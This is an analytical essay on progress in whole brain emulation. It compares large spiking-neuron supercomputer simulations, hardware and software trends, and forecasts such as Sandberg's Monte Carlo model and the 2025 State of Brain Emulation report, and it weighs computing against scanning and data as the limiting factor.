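Nearly all the largest models use integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one is a single point whose voltage rises with every incoming spike, leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold.

In 2013, German and Japanese researchers announced that they had simulated 1.73 billion of these neurons using the whole K computer. Gizmodo reported that one second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the software they used. The neurons were connected at random, and synapses between excitatory neurons changed strength with the timing of spikes.

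In 2019, Igarashi and colleagues simulated a 1,073-square-centimeter sheet of cortex on the K computer. They based its cell types and connections on data mainly from the mouse motor cortex.

Lu, Du and colleagues simulated as many neurons as a whole human brain has in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, journal publication 2024). They used 14,012 graphics chips with a combined peak of 151 petaflops. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 times slower when they fired about 30 times. Each cortical neuron received 1,000 synapses on average and each cerebellar neuron only 100. Lu and colleagues note that a real neuron can have as many as 10,000, and they attribute the reduction to limits on communication and memory bandwidth.

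Feng and colleagues' 2026 run on LineShine had about twice as many synapses. They report its operation rate but no slowdown factor.

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) expect the exascale machine JUPITER to hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their largest real runs used 1,024 graphics chips on another machine, Leonardo, and had about 2.6 trillion synapses. To estimate larger cases, they had four chips build only their own share of a much bigger network. This tests memory use and construction time but not simulation speed.

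The last column of the table divides the number of synapses by the slowdown factor, which gives the number of synapses the machine could have simulated in real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor | Real-time synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K | 2,400 | 4.3 billion |
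| Cortical sheet, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K, 77% of nodes | About 350 | 70 billion |
| Human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 | 400 to 735 billion |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku | Up to 32 | 0.8 billion |
| Human-scale brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 81% of nodes | Not given | – |
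| Human cortex, projected | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | JUPITER | Not given | – |

These runs don't show a clear trend. IBM's cat-scale model of 2009 was equivalent to 104 billion synapses simulated in real time, on a 0.5-petaflops machine. Lu and colleagues' best figure, about 15 years later, is seven times higher, on hardware 300 times faster. By that comparison, brain simulation has fallen much further behind than Linpack. But their figure is also 170 times higher than that of the K computer's 2013 run, on hardware only 13 times faster.

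The two starting points give opposite answers because the programs did different work. The 2013 model updated its neurons every tenth of a millisecond and let many of its synapses change through learning. Lu and colleagues' model exchanged spikes once a millisecond and kept its synapses fixed. IBM's program was evidently very efficient for its time. Differences like these can outweigh a decade of hardware growth, so we can't assume that a delay calculated from Linpack also applies to brain models.

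### Scaling up the mouse cortex

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku is the best available test of the roadmap's level 5, because its neurons have internal structure. Japanese researchers built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. According to the institute, the model tracks ion flows and membrane voltage in many compartments of each neuron, across 86 brain regions. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, as saying that much smaller models at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. This one took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

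The simplest way to estimate the computer needed for real time is to multiply Fugaku's Linpack speed by the slowdown factor:

0.442 exaflops × 32 = 14.1 exaflops.

The roadmap implies that emulating a mouse brain at level 5 would take 10 exaflops (10^19 FLOPS). The two figures measure different things, and they are close because several large differences happen to offset each other.

- The model covers only the cortex, with 9 million of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Scaling by neuron count gives 110 exaflops for the whole brain. That is probably too high, because many of the other neurons are in the cerebellum and may need much less computing each.
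- The model is less detailed. Hundreds of compartments in each of 9 million neurons make a few billion in total, while the roadmap's assumptions imply 10^12 for a mouse. According to Neulite, the simulator's website, the neurons also follow a "perisomatic" model, which puts active ion channels only around the cell body.
- The roadmap counts operations that the model needs, while 14.1 exaflops is the speed of a machine that spent most of its time waiting for data. At 7.31 petaflops and a slowdown factor of 32, the model needs only 0.23 exaflops of useful arithmetic, about 2% of the roadmap's figure.

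When this mouse cortex could run in real time depends on which benchmark the model's speed tracks. If it speeds up in step with Linpack, the top system will need 14.1 exaflops, or 6.4 times LineShine's score. At seven years per tenfold increase, that will take until early 2032, whereas the old Linpack trend would have reached it in 2023. If the model speeds up in step with HPCG, the top system will need 512 petaflops on that benchmark, which is 32 times Fugaku's score and 23 times LineShine's. At 9.1 years per tenfold increase, that will take until late 2038.

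The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, according to GeekWire, or 2,300 times as many as the model. With the same amount of computation per neuron, a real-time simulation of the cortex would need a machine with a Linpack speed of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPS. This is about three times the roadmap's printed figure for level 5, and the top system would reach it in 2055 instead of 2052. The result supports the roadmap's order of magnitude, but it assumes that a human neuron needs no more compartments or synapses than a mouse neuron.

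Arkhipov also said that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Even if it fit in memory, with the same amount of computation per neuron it would run about 21,000 times slower than real time, taking almost six hours to simulate each second.

A simpler monkey model shows how much of the computing demand comes from detail. Golosio and colleagues simulated patches of 32 areas of macaque cortex with 4.1 million integrate-and-fire neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as in the mouse model. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips. The chips' combined 64-bit peak is roughly 0.2 petaflops, so running in real time would take about 3.4 petaflops, about 4,000 times less than the mouse model requires.

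### Gains from better software

Much of the progress on the K computer came from software. NEST, an open-source simulator for spiking networks, stores each synapse on the node that holds the target neuron. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, from 2012, put K's capacity at 100 million neurons and 1 trillion synapses. Two years later, Kunkel and colleagues raised it to 11.1 trillion synapses. On a machine with 100,000 cores, a neuron with 10,000 targets rarely has more than one on the same core, so they removed the storage meant for longer lists of targets. Other changes to the format saved 22 bytes per synapse, or 229 terabytes for 10.4 trillion synapses, which is a sixth of K's memory. But part of the gain came from using more of the machine, since this was the first version of NEST that could use all of K.

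Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, then changed how NEST sends spikes. Previously, every node received every spike in the network and checked whether it held any of the spike's targets. With more than 10,000 nodes, a node usually held none. The new version sends each spike only to the nodes that hold its targets, and the memory used on each node no longer grows with the size of the whole network. This cut simulation time by more than 55% on all 28,672 nodes of JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer, and allowed a network of 16.8 trillion synapses on K.

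Cutting a program's run time by 55% makes it 2.2 times faster. At the top supercomputer's current rate of improvement, hardware takes 2.4 years to deliver the same gain.

Igarashi and colleagues used the brain's layout instead. The cortex and cerebellum are layered sheets that contain 99% of the brain's neurons, and most connections in them are short. If each node simulates one square tile of the sheet, it exchanges spikes mainly with the nodes simulating neighboring tiles.

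Feng and colleagues combined several methods on LineShine. Their program bundles spikes that are heading the same way into larger packets. Because a real spike takes time to travel along a nerve fiber, the program can also deliver the message in the background. The whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than it did with standard communication routines, a gain equal to 1.4 to 3.9 years of hardware growth.

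Their largest memory saving comes from a method that lets the program regenerate synapses from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. But it works only if synapses never change, which rules out learning.

Some software improvements don't bring simulations closer to running in real time. Golosio and colleagues cut the time needed to build their macaque network from 686 seconds to 56, but the simulation ran at almost the same speed as before.

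### Which expectations came true?

| Expectation | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near real-time simulation at the scale of the human cortex in 2019 | 2009 | Neuron count reached, but at least 65 times slower than life |
| Detailed model of the human brain within ten years | 2009 | Not met; detailed models have reached a mouse cortex |
| Simulation of every nerve cell and synapse on exascale machines, hopefully within a decade | 2013 | 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine in 2026 |
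| Human-scale cortex within five years | 2019 | Neuron count reached by 2024, with too few synapses |

The first two rows are IBM's and Henry Markram's forecasts, the third is Markus Diesmann's, and the fourth comes from Igarashi and colleagues. The forecasts about size came true roughly on time or a few years late, though only for integrate-and-fire neurons, while those about speed and biological detail did not come true.

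IBM's forecast was too optimistic about the computing power each synapse needs as well as the growth of supercomputers. Its team expected a real-time simulation of about 1.9 × 10^14 synapses to need a little over 1 exaflops. Lu and colleagues' run implies 0.151 × 65 = 9.8 exaflops for a quarter as many synapses, or about 39 exaflops for IBM's number. On the old trend, the top system would have reached 39 exaflops in 2025, and on the new one it will do so in 2035. The higher requirement moves the date from 2019 to 2025, and slower growth adds the other ten years. The estimate is rough because it uses a theoretical peak speed and one team's software, and a more efficient program would make the date earlier.

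Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, interpret the same run more optimistically. It simulated roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses on roughly a tenth of an exascale machine, so they conclude that today's largest computers are "in the ballpark" for modeling every synapse. This is reasonable if the model can run slowly. But they also want simulations much faster than real time, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. At 65 times slower than real time, simulating one week takes 15 months. They expect learning and branching neurons to require much more computation, possibly so much that neurons rather than synapses account for most of the total.

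### A human number of neurons is not a human brain

Lu and colleagues' model comes closer to representing a particular person's brain than the other large simulations do. They scanned the brain of Jianfeng Feng, one of the researchers, and used the scans to set the number of neurons in each of 23,863 small blocks of tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks. The average block holds 3.6 million neurons. They connected individual neurons at random, so repeating the process with the same scans would produce a different network with the same statistics.

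They also adjusted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, to match Feng's brain activity as measured by functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. The model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with those measured at rest, but the procedure had tuned the model to those same signals, so this is a weaker test than it seems. For a task in which Feng rated pictures, the researchers fitted only the visual input region, and the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. Each of these signals averages over millions of neurons, so many different networks could produce the same signal.

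The mouse cortex simulation includes more biological detail, but it also isn't a copy of an individual animal's cortex. Arkhipov warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulation leaves out learning and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

Fitting a large model to one individual would also take many runs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls large spiking models poorly suited to this, citing a model of one human hemisphere that takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors. The same review describes a whole-brain fruit fly model that follows measured wiring instead of statistics. It has about 100,000 neurons, still of the integrate-and-fire type, and 50 million synapses.

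## Is computing power what holds emulation back?

Emulating a brain requires a fast enough computer, a sufficiently detailed brain scan, and the knowledge to turn that scan into a working model. If the scan or the knowledge takes longer than the computer, slower supercomputer growth may not delay emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power to be one of the main obstacles. Recent assessments mostly forecast that brain data will come last, but they are based on much simpler neuron models than the roadmap was.

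### The latest of three dates

An emulation can start running only when its last requirement arrives, so

emulation date = max(computing date, scanning date, understanding date),

where max means the latest of the dates in brackets. "Understanding" here is the knowledge that turns a scan into a model whose neurons behave like the real ones. The table shows two invented examples, each with and without a ten-year delay in computing.

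| Example | Computing | Scanning | Understanding | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no delay | 2050 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
| A, computing ten years late | 2060 | 2040 | 2045 | 2060 |
| B, no delay | 2035 | 2060 | 2055 | 2060 |
| B, computing ten years late | 2045 | 2060 | 2055 | 2060 |

In example A, computing is the last requirement to be met, so a ten-year delay in computing makes the emulation ten years late. In example B, the computer would have been ready 25 years before the scan. The same delay reduces that gap to 15 years, and the emulation still arrives on the original date. If the computer would have been ready four years before everything else, a ten-year delay would make the emulation six years late.

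Nobody knows the three dates, so a forecast has to use probabilities. Let p be the probability that computing would come last without any delay. If computing is delayed by d years, the average emulation date moves later by at least p × d years and at most d years. The minimum is p × d because emulation is delayed by the full d years whenever computing would have come last. If p is one half, a ten-year delay moves the average date later by five to ten years.

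The three requirements affect each other, although the formula treats them as independent. Researchers use computers to trace neurons in scans and to fit models to recordings, so slower computers could delay that work too. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that slow progress in one field can also reduce demand and funding for the others.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how often each requirement would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for its uncertain inputs many times and counts the outcomes. Each of the 100,000 scenarios in this one combines six inputs:

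- Level of detail: centered on detailed electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. This sets the required speed.
- Computer budget: between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing per dollar: a curve fitted to historical data.
- Start of serious work on brain-scale scanning: any time in the next 30 years, with equal probability.
- Time to develop scanning: about ten years from that start, with a standard deviation of ten.
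- Time to reach sufficient understanding: counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware curve is S-shaped, with growth that is roughly exponential at first and then levels off because physical limits must eventually stop it. Each scenario has its own curve, fitted to a random resample of a dataset from 2006. The curves vary widely in 2100, with a median of 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar and a 90% range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46. In 20% of scenarios, hardware levels off too early for emulation ever to arrive.

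Sandberg also ran the model with an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus and with an exponential curve with no upper limit. The dates below cover only scenarios in which an emulation arrives.

| Hardware curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Computing last | Scanning last | Understanding last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main dataset | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
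| S-shaped, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

By the rule above, a ten-year delay in computing would move the average date by at least 5.6 years with the main dataset and at least 3.2 years with the Nordhaus data. Changing the historical data is therefore enough to change which requirement most often comes last. Hardware grows more slowly in the exponential version, because its curve follows the long-run average and largely misses the faster growth after 2000. As a result, the median date is 51 years later and computing usually comes last. All three curves describe computing per dollar, so slower growth on the TOP500 affects them only to the extent that price-performance has slowed too.

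The results also depend on an optimistic assumption about scanning. On average, serious work on scanning starts in 2029 in the model and takes 11.7 years, so the technology is ready by about 2041. This is one reason scanning is so rarely the last requirement to be met.

The computing requirement may also contain an error. Sandberg equates 10^27 MIPS with roughly the proteome level, which the roadmap puts at 10^26 FLOPS. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, Sandberg's figure is ten million times larger. If the model used that figure, it overstates how often computing power is the last requirement to be met. If only the label is wrong, the results are unaffected. Sandberg describes the inputs as personal guesses and recommends treating the predictions with considerable skepticism.

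Slower growth in computing power can limit how many emulations run at first, or how fast they run, even when it doesn't delay the first one. If understanding the brain is the last requirement to be met, computers may by then be so cheap that a project can immediately run many copies, or run one copy very fast. If speed per dollar grows tenfold every 6.7 years, its recent rate for supercomputers, a ten-year delay in computing means that the same money buys about 1/31 as many copies on the day of the breakthrough, because 10^(10 ÷ 6.7) is about 31.

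### What the 2025 report says about hardware

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their roadmap that the two factors most likely to hold back large simulations were computing power for real-time runs and money for automated scanning facilities. They expected neuron models to need only ordinary progress, although they noted that extra money does less to fill gaps in understanding than to improve computers or microscopes.

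Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the State of Brain Emulation Report. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the roadmap's figures for a human brain span 15 orders of magnitude, and they calculate requirements for two reference cases. The simpler case uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels and includes synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Both leave out long-term learning, so neither emulation could form new memories.

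The summary page of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives approximate requirements for running brain emulations in real time. The last column shows El Capitan's memory and its theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision the report assumes.

| | Mouse brain | Human brain | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5–10 petaflops | About 10 exaflops | 44 exaflops |
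| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes | 5.4 petabytes |

On these figures, one existing public machine, El Capitan, is large enough to emulate a human brain. But it reaches 44 exaflops only with circuits built for multiplying matrices, which a brain model may be unable to use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a brain model can't use them. The post estimates that the more complex case needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS. An H100 chip runs at 67 teraflops without its matrix circuits, so the model would need about 209,000 H100s, slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025.

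Raw speed has also improved faster than any other aspect of computer performance. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for three kinds of hardware performance, and the last column shows these rates as decade times.

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Decade time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing speed | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4-fold | 13.7 years |

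Over ten years, these rates multiply processing speed by 243, memory bandwidth by 10 and bandwidth between chips by 5. Processors therefore spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), attributes most of the slowness of the human-scale run by Lu and colleagues to communication between chips rather than a lack of raw computing power. For this reason, the 2025 report describes memory and chip connections as a greater concern than raw speed. If a model needs ten times more bandwidth between chips than machines offer, hardware progress alone would take almost 14 years to supply it.

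Adding more chips doesn't remove this limit, because all the chips have to exchange spikes before the model can advance to its next step. A typical step covers 100 microseconds of simulated time, so the chips have 100 microseconds to complete it when the model runs in real time, and one microsecond when it runs a hundred times faster. The LessWrong post compares that one microsecond to a single trip across the network and back.

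Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven software, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, could cut the computing required for emulation by a few factors of ten. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and neurons with detailed ion channels still need constant updates.

### Why data may come last

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data more fundamental than any of these hardware limits. The best evidence is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. According to Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Researchers have therefore had enough computing power to simulate the worm for some forty years, but they still can't reproduce its behavior accurately.

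A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly or quickly each one responds. Researchers have to measure those values in living neurons. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons while it is held still, and fewer than a third while it crawls. The worm is unusually hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so other animals may be less difficult than the worm suggests. Still, the fruit fly presents a similar problem. Researchers have mapped the connections of all its roughly 140,000 neurons, and a 2024 model based on that map reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. But most of the simulated brain was silent during the test, and the model couldn't fly or learn.

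Recording capacity has also grown slowly. By Schons's figures, electrodes in the 1980s sampled about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 values per second. Optical methods now sample a million neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 values per second. That is a 20,000-fold increase in about forty years, or tenfold every 9.3 years. The 2025 report estimates a hundredfold improvement since 2008, or tenfold every 8.5 years. Even after their slowdown, the fastest supercomputers have improved faster.

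Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would produce 1.4 × 10^10 values per second for a mouse and 1.7 × 10^13 for a human. If recording capacity grows tenfold every 9.3 years, it will reach the mouse rate in about 26 years and the human rate in about 55. The human estimate is probably meaningless, because Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would instead have to infer how human neurons behave from their shape and molecules. One experiment lends this idea some support, having found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But nobody can yet infer the behavior of a whole circuit this way.

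Mapping a human brain's structure is possible in principle but would take an enormous amount of work. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the computer's tracing errors. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work. Imaging alone would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. An average date of 2041 for human scanning therefore looks early.

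Schons estimates that a first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. The LessWrong post puts imaging with a cheaper method at about $4 billion. Even the lower figure is more than six times the price of the El Capitan supercomputer.

People who build large simulations also describe data as a limit. After the mouse cortex run on Fugaku, the Allen Institute said the work showed that much larger models are achievable, but GeekWire reported that biologically realistic ones would need much more experimental data.

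### What neuroscientists forecast

In his 2025 paper, Igarashi attributes the lack of a human whole-brain simulation to both insufficient computing power and insufficient measurements. He forecasts a mouse-brain simulation in about 2034, only three years after supercomputers would be fast enough for a level 5 mouse model on the recalculated trend. That gap is too small to show which requirement he expects to be met last.

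A survey of neuroscientists produced much later dates. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports 312 responses, 230 of them complete, collected between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 were specialists in the physical basis of memory (12.1% of those reached) and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (a response rate of 7.3%).

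The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that reproduces the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behavior would be "indistinguishable from the biological version". For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one member would have been emulated. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
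|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date of 2125 is imprecise because respondents chose from a fixed list, with 2095 and 2150 as the neighboring options. Anyone whose estimate fell between about 2110 and 2137 should have picked 2125. Because response rates were so low, people interested in the subject may also be overrepresented, although invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory.

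Most respondents probably expected something other than computing to hold up human emulation, unless they were assuming very slow hardware growth. The survey had no question about what would cause the wait, but the median date for human emulation is 60 years after the median date for mouse emulation. If a human brain needs a thousand times more computing than a mouse brain, hardware growth at seven years per factor of ten accounts for only 21 of those years. For computing to explain the whole gap, a tenfold increase would have to take 20 years.

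Schons is far more optimistic. He suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. His error margins are ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as whole brain emulation. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and represent a generic brain, which would not meet the survey's definition or the usual one.

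### How computing could come last again

The 2025 report's estimate of the computing power required is far lower than the roadmap's, mainly because it assumes simpler neurons. According to the LessWrong post, synapses account for 98% of the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS in the more complex case. The neurons, with five compartments each, account for the remaining 2%, or 2.8 × 10^17 FLOPS. The roadmap's level 5 has 10,000 compartments per neuron, 2,000 times as many. If each compartment took the same computing power, the neurons would need 5.6 × 10^20 FLOPS, close to the 10^21 that the roadmap's inputs imply.

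The two reports therefore give roughly similar estimates of the computation each compartment requires, but different estimates of how many compartments a neuron needs. A factor of 2,000 is 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take 23 years at the top supercomputer's present rate of growth. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but that very detailed models could need hundreds. Using 500 compartments per neuron, a hundred times more than in the original estimate, would only triple the original total, to 4.2 × 10^19 FLOPS, because synapses account for so much of that total.

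Emulating the brain in molecular detail would require much more computing power. The roadmap's metabolome level needs 10^25 FLOPS, about 700,000 times more than the 2025 report's complex case. If scans and neuron models were ready in the late 2040s, a computer for that level would arrive in 2073, about 25 years later. Even a supercomputer that meets the printed level 5 requirement would arrive in 2052, a few years after the scans and models. Wang and Aimone also ask whether the brain's complexity will be a bigger challenge than its size.

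Neuroscientists disagree about how much biological detail matters. In the survey, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details. But a majority thought that extracting a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. The computer might not need to simulate those molecules, because it could use the measurements once to set the strength of each synapse and then run a simpler model.

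Computing power could also be the last requirement met because brain mapping speeds up. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse wiring diagram would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading, the correction of tracing errors, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many possible ways to join neuron fragments and uses a second model to pick out the results that look like real neurons. It increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If the same gain applied to a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million, about as much as imaging.

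Two other methods make neurons easier to trace. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a water-absorbing gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Protein barcodes, which the nonprofit E11 Bio is developing, mark each neuron with its own combination of colors so that software can match separated fragments. With all three advances, Schons thinks a mouse wiring diagram could take about five years and cost $100 million.

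These gains apply to only part of the work. Someone still has to fix, slice, expand, stain and image the tissue, and AI can't make the chemistry run much faster. According to the LessWrong post, scanning a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy would take an estimated 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers. Schons also doubts that faster tracing would speed up the whole project in proportion, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps.

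Faster mapping would not show how synapses change during learning. The microscopes that can resolve synapses require dead tissue, so they cannot image the same synapse before and after an experience. The LessWrong post calls the rules governing these changes the critical uncertainty, and proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the molecular results. Nobody knows how many such measurements an emulation would need, but the post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.
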